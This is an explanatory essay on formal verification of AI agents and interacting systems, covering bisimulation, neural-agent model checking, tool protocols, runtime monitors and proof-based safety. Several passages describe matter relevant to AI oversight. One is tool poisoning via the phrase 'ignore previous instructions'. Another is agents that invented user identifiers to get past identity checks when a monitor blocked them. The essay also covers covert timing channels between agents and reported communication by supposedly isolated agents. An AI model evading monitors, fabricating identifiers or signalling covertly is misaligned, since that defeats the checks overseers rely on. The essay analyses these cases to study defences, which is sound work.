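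An engineer can use the metric to shrink a model by merging states within a distance ε of a chosen state. In this form of the metric, the bound by Ferns and colleagues means that merging changes a state's value by at most 2ε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.005 therefore keeps the error to at most 0.1 points.

Computing the metric takes a lot of computation. Each round solves one transport problem for every action and every pair of states. According to *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), each problem takes time of order n³ log n in the worst case, where n is the number of states. Solving the original decision problem directly usually takes less computation, so the metric is mainly worth computing when an engineer can reuse it.

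### Rare catastrophes

Two agents separated by a small distance have similar expected discounted rewards, but their risks may still differ seriously. Suppose agent x earns one point per round forever. Agent y does the same, except that in each round it has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, after which it earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the distance between x and the failed state is 10, the discounted value of earning a point in every round. The distance between x and y is about 0.00009, but y has about a 63% chance of failing within a million rounds.

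The bound is correct, since the two values differ by exactly that amount. But discounting gives almost no weight to anything after the first hundred rounds, and the model treats failure only as lost income. A larger penalty for failure would increase the distance proportionally, but the engineer has to choose the penalty and include the failed state in the model. The bound compares the best possible behaviour from each state, and a trained agent may behave worse. An engineer who worries about a particular failure should therefore also compute the probability of reaching it during the system's lifetime.

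Removing the discount makes the distance sensitive to rare events, but it can also give nearly identical agents the maximum distance of 1. Consider two agents that answer offers forever, one accepting with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.51. Even if we pair their answers to agree as often as possible, they disagree with probability 0.01 each round, and a disagreement counts as distance 1. So d = 0.99d + 0.01, which gives d = 1. The distance is also 1 if the second agent accepts with probability 0.500001, because the share of accepted offers over an endless run still distinguishes the two agents. If both probabilities are exactly 0.50, the distance is 0.

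*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies such jumps in systems that have facts and probabilities but no rewards. It defines a stricter relation, robust bisimilarity, and gives an efficient algorithm for it. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi and Kiefer, 2026) proves that two states are robustly bisimilar exactly when their distance stays small under all sufficiently small changes to the probabilities. It also characterises when the distance between inequivalent states can jump, and reports that checking this adds little to the computation needed for the distance itself. An engineer whose probabilities are estimates can therefore check whether a distance of zero would stay close to zero if the estimates were slightly wrong.

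### Neural agents as transition systems

We can model a neural network that controls an agent as part of a transition system, even though the network may have no readable program. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies this approach to one or more agents with recurrent networks, which keep a memory from step to step. A state consists of the environment's state and every agent's memory. At each step, every agent observes part of the environment, and its network computes an action and a new memory. The environment then moves to one of the states that the agents' joint action allows.

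The states contain real numbers, so there are infinitely many and no tool can list them all. Instead, the method uses constraints to describe all runs of a given length at once. It makes one copy of the variables for each time step and links neighbouring copies with the equations of the networks and the environment. This is called unrolling. To check whether a property always holds after ten steps, a solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints and violate the property. If none exist, the property holds on every run.

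The method relies on networks being built from simple pieces. A common one is the ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. One yes-or-no variable and a few linear inequalities describe it exactly. The problem then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which is a standard optimisation problem, but the search can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables.

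A faster method, bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value each variable can take. It can prove a property but may also leave the question open. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and an output z that starts at 0:

```
y1 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
new z = ReLU(y1 - y2 + old z)
```

Considered separately, y₁ can be as high as 1 and y₂ as low as 0, so bound propagation lets z rise by 1 per step and cannot prove that z is at most 2 after three steps. But y₁ is never larger than y₂, so z stays at 0, and the exact constraints prove this. Bound propagation can also simplify the exact constraints. It shows that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second unit outputs its input unchanged and needs no binary variable.

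Properties with a fixed time limit are decidable in this setting, but linear temporal logic without time limits is undecidable. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use methods that do not always succeed. To refute "eventually", the solver searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal, since the run can repeat that loop forever. To prove "always", it searches for an invariant, a set of states that contains all the initial states and that no step leaves. For example, if every state reachable in n steps is also reachable in fewer, the states reachable in fewer than n steps form an invariant.

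### What the 2025 experiments verified

The experiments used standard control tasks with small networks:

| Task | Recurrent layers × units | Property | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 1 × 16, 1 × 32, 2 × 16 | the pole and the cart always stay within limits | unlimited, search depth 9 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 1 × 10, 1 × 20, 2 × 10 | the pendulum eventually gets close to upright | unlimited, search depth 20 |
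| Land a spacecraft | 2 × 32 | the tilt is within a limit after t steps | t up to 10 |
| Two or four agents cover landmarks | 2 × 8 per agent | the first agent reaches a landmark and stays, or keeps reaching one | up to 9 |

On the cart task, the solver proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. It disproved this for the network with a single layer of 16 units in less than 3 seconds. For the network with a single layer of 32 units, checking one of four angle limits took more than two hours, and checking two others exceeded the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

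On the landing task, ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds. Hosseini and colleagues measured a speed-up of about four times over the previous best method at ten steps, although they describe it as about an order of magnitude at longer horizons. With several agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

The physics of these tasks involves trigonometric functions, which the constraints cannot express exactly. The experiments replace these functions with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proofs apply to the approximated environment. Extending the proofs to the original simulation would require accounting for the approximation error.

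Earlier work checked other combinations of agents and properties. In 2019, Michael Akintunde and colleagues verified single agents with recurrent networks over a fixed number of steps, but their method timed out on the landing task after five steps. In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues checked strategic properties of several neural agents, using time-limited formulas and networks without memory. The 2025 framework adds memory and unlimited time, but its temporal formulas describe runs and cannot express what a group of agents can achieve.

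### Strategies from a language model

For strategic properties, finding a strategy is often harder than checking one. Natural ATL is a variant of ATL for reasoning about whether a group has a strategy simple enough to write down. Each agent has an ordered list of rules, such as "if the alarm is on, lock the door; otherwise wait", and follows the first rule whose condition holds. The total length of the conditions in all the group's rules can be at most a given number k. Existing tools search the possible lists, whose number grows exponentially with k.

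*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the strategy. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, receives a description of the game, the group, its goal and the bound k, and writes a list of rules for each member. A program rejects malformed answers. The model checker VITAMIN then removes the actions the rules exclude and checks whether every remaining run achieves the goal. If a strategy fails but ordinary ATL does not rule out success, the language model gets an explanation and tries again.

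Experts built some of the dataset's 4,211 games by hand, and a program derived the rest from those. The pipeline's reported accuracy was 92% on 1,411 cases. In 41 of the 113 errors, the language model proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected. In the other 72, it found no strategy although one exists in ordinary ATL. Some of these 72 may not be real errors, because the strategy may exist in ordinary ATL but not within the bound k. The evaluation left out 51 cases in which the language model ran out of space for its answer. If the 1,411 cases don't include these, counting them as failures lowers the accuracy to about 89%.

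If the checker, VITAMIN, is correct and the game describes the real system, an accepted strategy works regardless of how the language model produced it. The 41 wrong proposals therefore lower the success rate but do not lead to false claims. If no strategy is found, one may still exist, unless the ATL check shows that even unrestricted strategies fail.

This asymmetry also affects the speed comparison. The pipeline took about 200 seconds on a game with 50 states, a group of 11 agents and k = 100, while the older tool NatSTV timed out at 14 states, with a group of three and k = 10. But NatSTV searches exhaustively and can establish that no strategy exists. It is also much faster on small games, taking 0.8 seconds for six states, compared with 70 seconds for the new pipeline.

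### Learning a bisimulation and then proving it

The same division of labour can produce a bisimulation. Partition refinement is impractical for programs with huge or infinite state spaces. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, guess a partition from samples and then check it. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. A learner finds a decision tree that sorts states into finitely many classes and satisfies the conditions for a bisimulation on a sample of pairs of states.
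2. A solver searches the entire state space for a pair in the same class that violates the conditions.
3. If it finds one, the pair joins the sample and the learner tries again. If no such pair exists, the partition is a bisimulation.

The bisimulation ignores steps that stay within a class, so it needs a safeguard against an agent that takes such steps forever while its counterpart moves on. The learner must therefore also find a ranking function, which assigns whole numbers to pairs of states. The number must fall each time one side delays a match, and it cannot fall below zero, so every delay ends.

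In one example, a program repeatedly subtracts one of two integers, x and y, from the other while x is positive. It has infinitely many states, but the procedure groups them into three classes. In one class, x ≤ 0 and the program has stopped. The other two contain running states and are separated by whether 2x ≤ y. One of these two contains exactly the states from which the program may either stop or run forever. An ordinary model checker can analyse the three-state system, and its results hold for the original program as long as the formulas do not use "next".

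Abate and colleagues report that their tool performs about as well as established ones on linear-time properties and better on branching-time properties of very large and infinite systems. The search may never end, because some systems have no finite bisimilar version. The learner uses samples, but the proof depends on a complete model, because the solver needs the program's exact transition rules and a fixed limit on the number of next states.

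Other researchers learn certificates, which prove a single property instead of reproducing all of a system's behaviour. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how to train a neural network as such a function by penalising violations of the proof conditions at sampled states. A solver is then given the full model and checks the conditions at every state.

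Without a known model, the guarantee has to be based on data. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) derives the model that the solver checks from a single recorded run of the system, so the proof depends on the assumptions that justify this step. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) learns from many sampled runs and gives a probabilistic guarantee, so rare failures that the sample missed remain possible. Even with a known model, checking a large network everywhere may take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) therefore checks the certificate while the system is running, but a violation may then be found only after deployment.

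## What can these methods guarantee about interacting AI systems?

Suppose a customer asks an agent based on a language model to pay an invoice. The agent exchanges messages with a bank's software, and a program around the model decides which of its requests to carry out. A guarantee about this system may concern the messages, that program, the model's own choices or what happens to the money. The evidence differs for each:

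| What the guarantee concerns | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Message protocol | Every request gets a result or an error | Proofs about mathematical models of protocols |
| Software around the model | No payment goes out without approval | Proofs for workflows fixed in advance, monitoring for the rest |
| The model's own choices | The agent requests the payment the customer wanted | Tests, with proofs only for very small networks |
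| Outcome in the world | The right supplier receives the money, once | Tests, with proofs only about a model of the world |

### A claimed bisimulation between two protocols

Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) both let an agent use an unfamiliar service by giving it a description of the service. SGD, a research framework from 2020, describes a service by its intents, which are things a user may want, such as booking a flight. Each intent has a name, a description, lists of required and optional "slots", such as the departure airport, and a flag that marks transactions, which need the user's approval. MCP is an industry standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting language models to external software. It describes each tool by a name, a description and a schema that lists the parameters, their types and which are required.

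*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) models both protocols as transition systems and maps SGD to MCP. An intent becomes a tool with the same name and description, and its slots become the tool's parameters. The flag has no equivalent in this model of MCP, so the mapping drops it. MCP also has features that SGD lacks, such as read-only resources, so the mapping reaches only part of MCP. The main theorem is that every SGD process is strongly bisimilar to its MCP counterpart.

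The rules for a valid request give these steps:

```
SGD:  intent --invoke--> ready --execute--> result
MCP:  tool --call--> checking --τ--> ready --execute--> result
```

In the theorem, "invoke" and "call" count as the same action. In the bisimulation game, the challenger plays "invoke" and the matcher answers with "call". The challenger then plays "execute" in SGD, and the matcher loses because "checking" allows only the internal step τ. The two systems are therefore not strongly bisimilar. Weak bisimulation removes this obstacle because it ignores internal steps.

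Another gap is that SGD's rule checks only that every required slot has a value, while an ordinary schema check also tests types and permitted values. In one of Schlapbach's examples, a flight may depart only from ZRH, JFK or LHR. If the agent sends "ABC", SGD goes ahead with the booking, but a schema check returns an error. The mapping also has no clause for SGD processes that collect a slot, although the theorem covers all SGD processes. It maps SGD's "ready" state to an MCP state that has no steps under the rules, but the proof compares "ready" with a different state.

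Better definitions could probably close these gaps. Schlapbach's proofs are handwritten, and the paper recommends using a proof assistant to find any remaining gaps, as one did for Burrieza and colleagues.

### The missing approval

The flag is a more serious problem. Under SGD's rules, a transaction executes only with the user's approval, but the step is labeled "execute" whether or not it needed approval. Suppose one version of the intent "delete user" requires approval and another does not. The mapping sends both to the same tool. If the theorem were true, both would be bisimilar to that tool and therefore to each other. An engineer could then replace the first version with the second and remove the approval requirement, even though the two versions count as equivalent.

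Schlapbach proves that translating an intent to MCP and back loses the approval flag, which the paper calls critical for safety. Yet the paper counts the original translation as an equivalence of behaviour. These claims are consistent only because approval is not an observable action. If approval had its own label, SGD would have to perform "invoke, approve, execute", while MCP could go from "call" to "execute" with only an internal step in between. The two systems would then not even be weakly bisimilar.

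An equivalence covers only what the labels record, so before relying on one, an engineer should check that the labels can express every requirement that matters, including those about who approved an action and who received the data.

Schlapbach proposes MCP+, an extended protocol in which each tool also declares its side effects, whether it needs approval, how it can fail and which other tools must run first. Schlapbach claims that MCP+ and SGD correspond exactly, but under the paper's definitions they do not. The translation to SGD records only whether a tool writes or deletes data, not which, and the translation back labels all such tools "write", including those that delete data.

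The approval rule in MCP+ is still useful. In the model of a tool that writes or deletes, no run reaches "execute" without passing through "approval". A real server has this property only if its code follows the model.

Schlapbach also claims a proof against tool poisoning, an attack in which a tool's description contains instructions such as "ignore previous instructions". The proof relies on giving descriptions a data type that software cannot execute as code. But a language model reads the description as text and may still follow the instructions, which the proof does not rule out.

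### Monitoring each action

A runtime monitor checks each action before the software carries it out. We can think of the monitor as a small transition system that blocks any action for which it has no step. The monitor then simulates the agent, so if the monitor cannot reach a forbidden state, neither can the agent, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor.

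Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, survey 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety. These are some of the results they report, including one for a tool that checks workflows before they run:

| System | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Applies rules before each action | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents |
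| Agent-C | Checks the order of actions while the model writes its next one | Raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% |
| ProbGuard | Learns the probabilities of next steps from earlier runs, and warns of likely violations | Reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in household agents |
| AgentProof | Checks a workflow before deployment | 55% of 18 workflows failed a policy requiring a human checkpoint |

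AgentProof checks workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but it only works on workflows that are fixed in advance. Most deployed agents choose their next steps as they go. Monitors can check these agents, but only one step or a few steps at a time.

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task. In one study described by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions for users, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past identity checks.

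Blocking an agent's actions can push it towards doing nothing, which satisfies any specification made only of boxes. The specification therefore also has to require that the task can be completed, or that it eventually is. Agent-C addresses this by having the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one, which raised GPT-5's task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The evidence for these figures is limited. The study of blocked actions used two open-weight models on one benchmark, and nobody has replicated its exact figures. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims. They also acknowledge that a single reviewer selected the studies, and that a later check found 11 relevant papers missing. Only two of the 38 studies verify multi-agent systems. Both combine the agents into a single automaton, and neither uses ATL to check what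 a group of agents can achieve.

### Checking a whole plan

If an agent writes out its plan before acting, a tool can check the whole plan. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues tried this in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), using problems from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning tasks written in ordinary language. A language model translated each plan into a transition system and its goal into a formula of the form "F goal". Facts became yes-or-no variables, an action's preconditions became conditions on a step, and an extra variable kept the actions in order. The model checker NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached its goal.

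For comparison, Ramani and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each plan was valid:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Plans without a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with model checking | 95.89% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5 alone | 99.59% | none |
| GPT-4o with model checking | 52.06% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o alone | 80.37% | none |

The accuracy figures leave out plans without a usable answer. Even so, both models were more accurate without the formal check, and GPT-5 took about a third of the time without it. GPT-5's formal model sometimes passed the check even though it did not fully reflect the plan's intent. Since the same language model writes both the transition system and the formula, a single misunderstanding can affect both. The formal check produces a model that a person can inspect and a definite answer about that model, but it proves nothing about the plan if the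 translation is wrong.

Other studies also found frequent translation errors. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal planning language were well formed 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model was correct 34.2% of the time. For a tool that translates requirements into temporal formulas, they report accuracy between 44.4% and 86.11%, depending on how it resolves ambiguities. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

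A well-formed formula can easily have the wrong meaning. Suppose the requirement is that every payment needs its own prior approval:

- **G(pay → F approved)** lets the approval come after the payment.
- **¬pay U approved** puts an approval before the first payment, but that approval can then cover all later payments. The formula is also false on a run with no payments and no approvals.
- **G(pay → approved)** works if "approved" becomes true when the user approves a particular payment and false again once that payment has gone out.

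The last formula is correct only because the model tracks the right fact. Reviewers of a translated specification therefore have to check what its basic facts mean as well as its logical form.

### Negotiation between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in 2025, lets agents delegate tasks to each other and negotiate. It specifies how they exchange messages but does not address whether the resulting deals are good. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds rules for bargaining and auctions, and a program that checks every message before delivery. The program rejects messages that break a rule, such as one that reveals a bid before the auction closes. It flags but still delivers an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one.

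In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite preferences. If each takes the good it prefers, their combined value is 400 points. An even split gives them 300, or 75% of the maximum. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with two fairly small models. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum value among trials that ended in agreement:

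| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

In free conversation, both models did little better than an even split. The fixed format helped the larger model, and adding the checks barely changed its average. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that the checks made results more consistent for both models. The standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points for the smaller model, but only from 6.6 to 5.8 for the larger one. With 30 trials, the larger model's reduction could easily be due to chance.

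In the auction, three agents submit secret bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do, because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. In all 30 trials with each model, the item went to the agent that valued it most, at 90. That agent bid 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The inaccurate bids did not change who won, but an agent that bids 100 for an item worth 90 to it will lose money if the second-highest bid is 95.

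Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that looking only at outcomes would miss this difference. They suggest that runtime checks could catch such changes when a company replaces one model with another. However, the message checker receives only the bid, not the item's value to the agent. The experimenters could measure truthfulness because they had assigned the values. As with the missing approval, a check can only cover information that the model or the messages contain.

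### Verifying agents through shared memory

*Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) proposes a framework for agents that coordinate by updating shared facts rather than negotiating. Each agent sees a "slice" of the facts, and an update takes effect only if it satisfies a shared set of types and constraints. The global memory can be the combined content of the agents' local memories rather than a single store.

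The central theorem states that each agent's local run is stuttering bisimilar to its slice of the global run. Stuttering bisimulation lets one system stay where it is while the other takes steps that do not change the relevant facts. It preserves temporal formulas that do not use "next". The proof makes three assumptions:

- Every update satisfies the constraints and affects only its author's slice.
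- Every update eventually reaches all the agents whose slices it concerns.
- Each agent applies every update exactly once, in the order in which the updates took effect.

Even under these assumptions, an agent's memory may be out of date. A robot may enter a corridor because its memory still shows the corridor as free, although another robot has just gone in.

Zaichyk also claims that if every agent's local run satisfies a safety property, the global run does too. The proof assumes that the property concerns only facts in one agent's slice. If one agent sees only whether the north door is open and another sees only whether the south door is open, neither can check that the two doors are never open at the same time. In the equality negation task, too, agents could meet certain conditions separately but not together. An engineer can put the state of both doors in one agent's slice, but that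 agent still needs to receive updates in time.

The framework accepts updates from learned models because it checks the updates, not the reasoning behind them. If the checks are imperfect, several agents can check the same update. Zaichyk calculates that if each of three agents wrongly accepts an invalid update with probability 0.02, the chance that all three do is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. This assumes their errors are independent. If all three rely on the same language model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 2%.

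In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, 250 agents made 11,325 updates without accepting an invalid one. But the agents followed simple scripts that never produced invalid updates, so the only attempts to break the constraints were three that Zaichyk inserted. The experiment also checked only one direction of bisimulation, that each agent's memory followed the global run. Search agents "found" survivors at random, and there was no record of where survivors really were, so an update could satisfy every constraint and still be false.

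### Keeping agents from influencing each other

Zaichyk proves that an agent's memory does not change when an update concerns only facts outside that agent's slice. This resembles noninterference, a security property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that one agent's hidden actions do not affect what another agent can observe.

In the 1990s, Riccardo Focardi and Roberto Gorrieri expressed noninterference as an equivalence between processes. One version compares the system with its hidden actions removed to the system with a hidden agent using them. The system is secure if, for every possible hidden agent, what the observer sees of the second is weakly bisimilar to the first.

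Suppose an observer uses a tool that a hidden agent can lock and unlock:

```
free --use--> free
free --lock--> locked      locked --unlock--> free
```

Without the hidden actions, the observer can always use the tool. A hidden agent that locks the tool and then stops leaves the observer in a state where "use" is impossible, so the two systems are not weakly bisimilar. The hidden agent can influence the observer by deciding whether to lock the tool. Comparing traces would miss this, because in both systems the observer's traces contain only "use", repeated any number of times. As with agents P and Q in the first section, the systems differ in which actions remain possible.

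Now suppose the tool unlocks itself by an internal step after a short delay. The observer can always use it eventually, so the systems are weakly bisimilar and pass the test. But an observer with a clock can notice the delay, so the hidden agent could send it a message by locking the tool for a 1 and leaving it unlocked for a 0.

A proof of noninterference therefore assumes that the model contains every channel through which one agent could affect another, including timing, shared files, error messages and the load on a computer. Such an assumption failed in a case described by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

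Even when noninterference holds, agents can coordinate without communicating. Two copies of a model may make the same choice because their reasoning is similar, and programs with access to each other's source code can cooperate by each proving that the other will.

### The dispute over proof-based safety

Some researchers want proofs to cover what an AI system does to the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. They argued that testing cannot provide strong enough assurance for highly capable systems, because a system may behave differently in untested situations. That year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple,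 to develop tools for this approach.

The main objection is that the necessary world models and specifications do not exist. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world would cover at best rough approximations over short periods, because nobody can model or measure the world accurately enough. There is also no agreed way to translate a requirement such as "Do not harm anyone" into formulas, and the errors described above occurred in much simpler requirements.

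Supporters reply that a world model need not be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues allow models that include uncertainty and guarantees that set an upper limit on the probability of harm. Simulation supports part of this reply, because a safety proof carries over from a model to the world if the model allows everything the world can do, even if it also allows much that could never happen. However, the more a model allows, the harder it is to find a useful system that is safe in it. Observations can show that a model has left something out, but cannot prove that it includes everything.

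Another reply is that AI systems can do much of the verification work. Language models already write long proofs for proof assistants to check, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues. This makes proofs easier to produce but does not supply the right requirements. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck, and found no system that gives formal guarantees of safety for an agent's whole task.

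Supporters can also start with narrower goals, such as stopping an agent from making payments without approval or reading a particular file. A specification for these goals does not need to define harm in general. Much of the relevant "world" is software whose rules engineers can write down and check, so the guarantees would not require a model of human society. They would still require a complete list of the ways an agent can act on that software.
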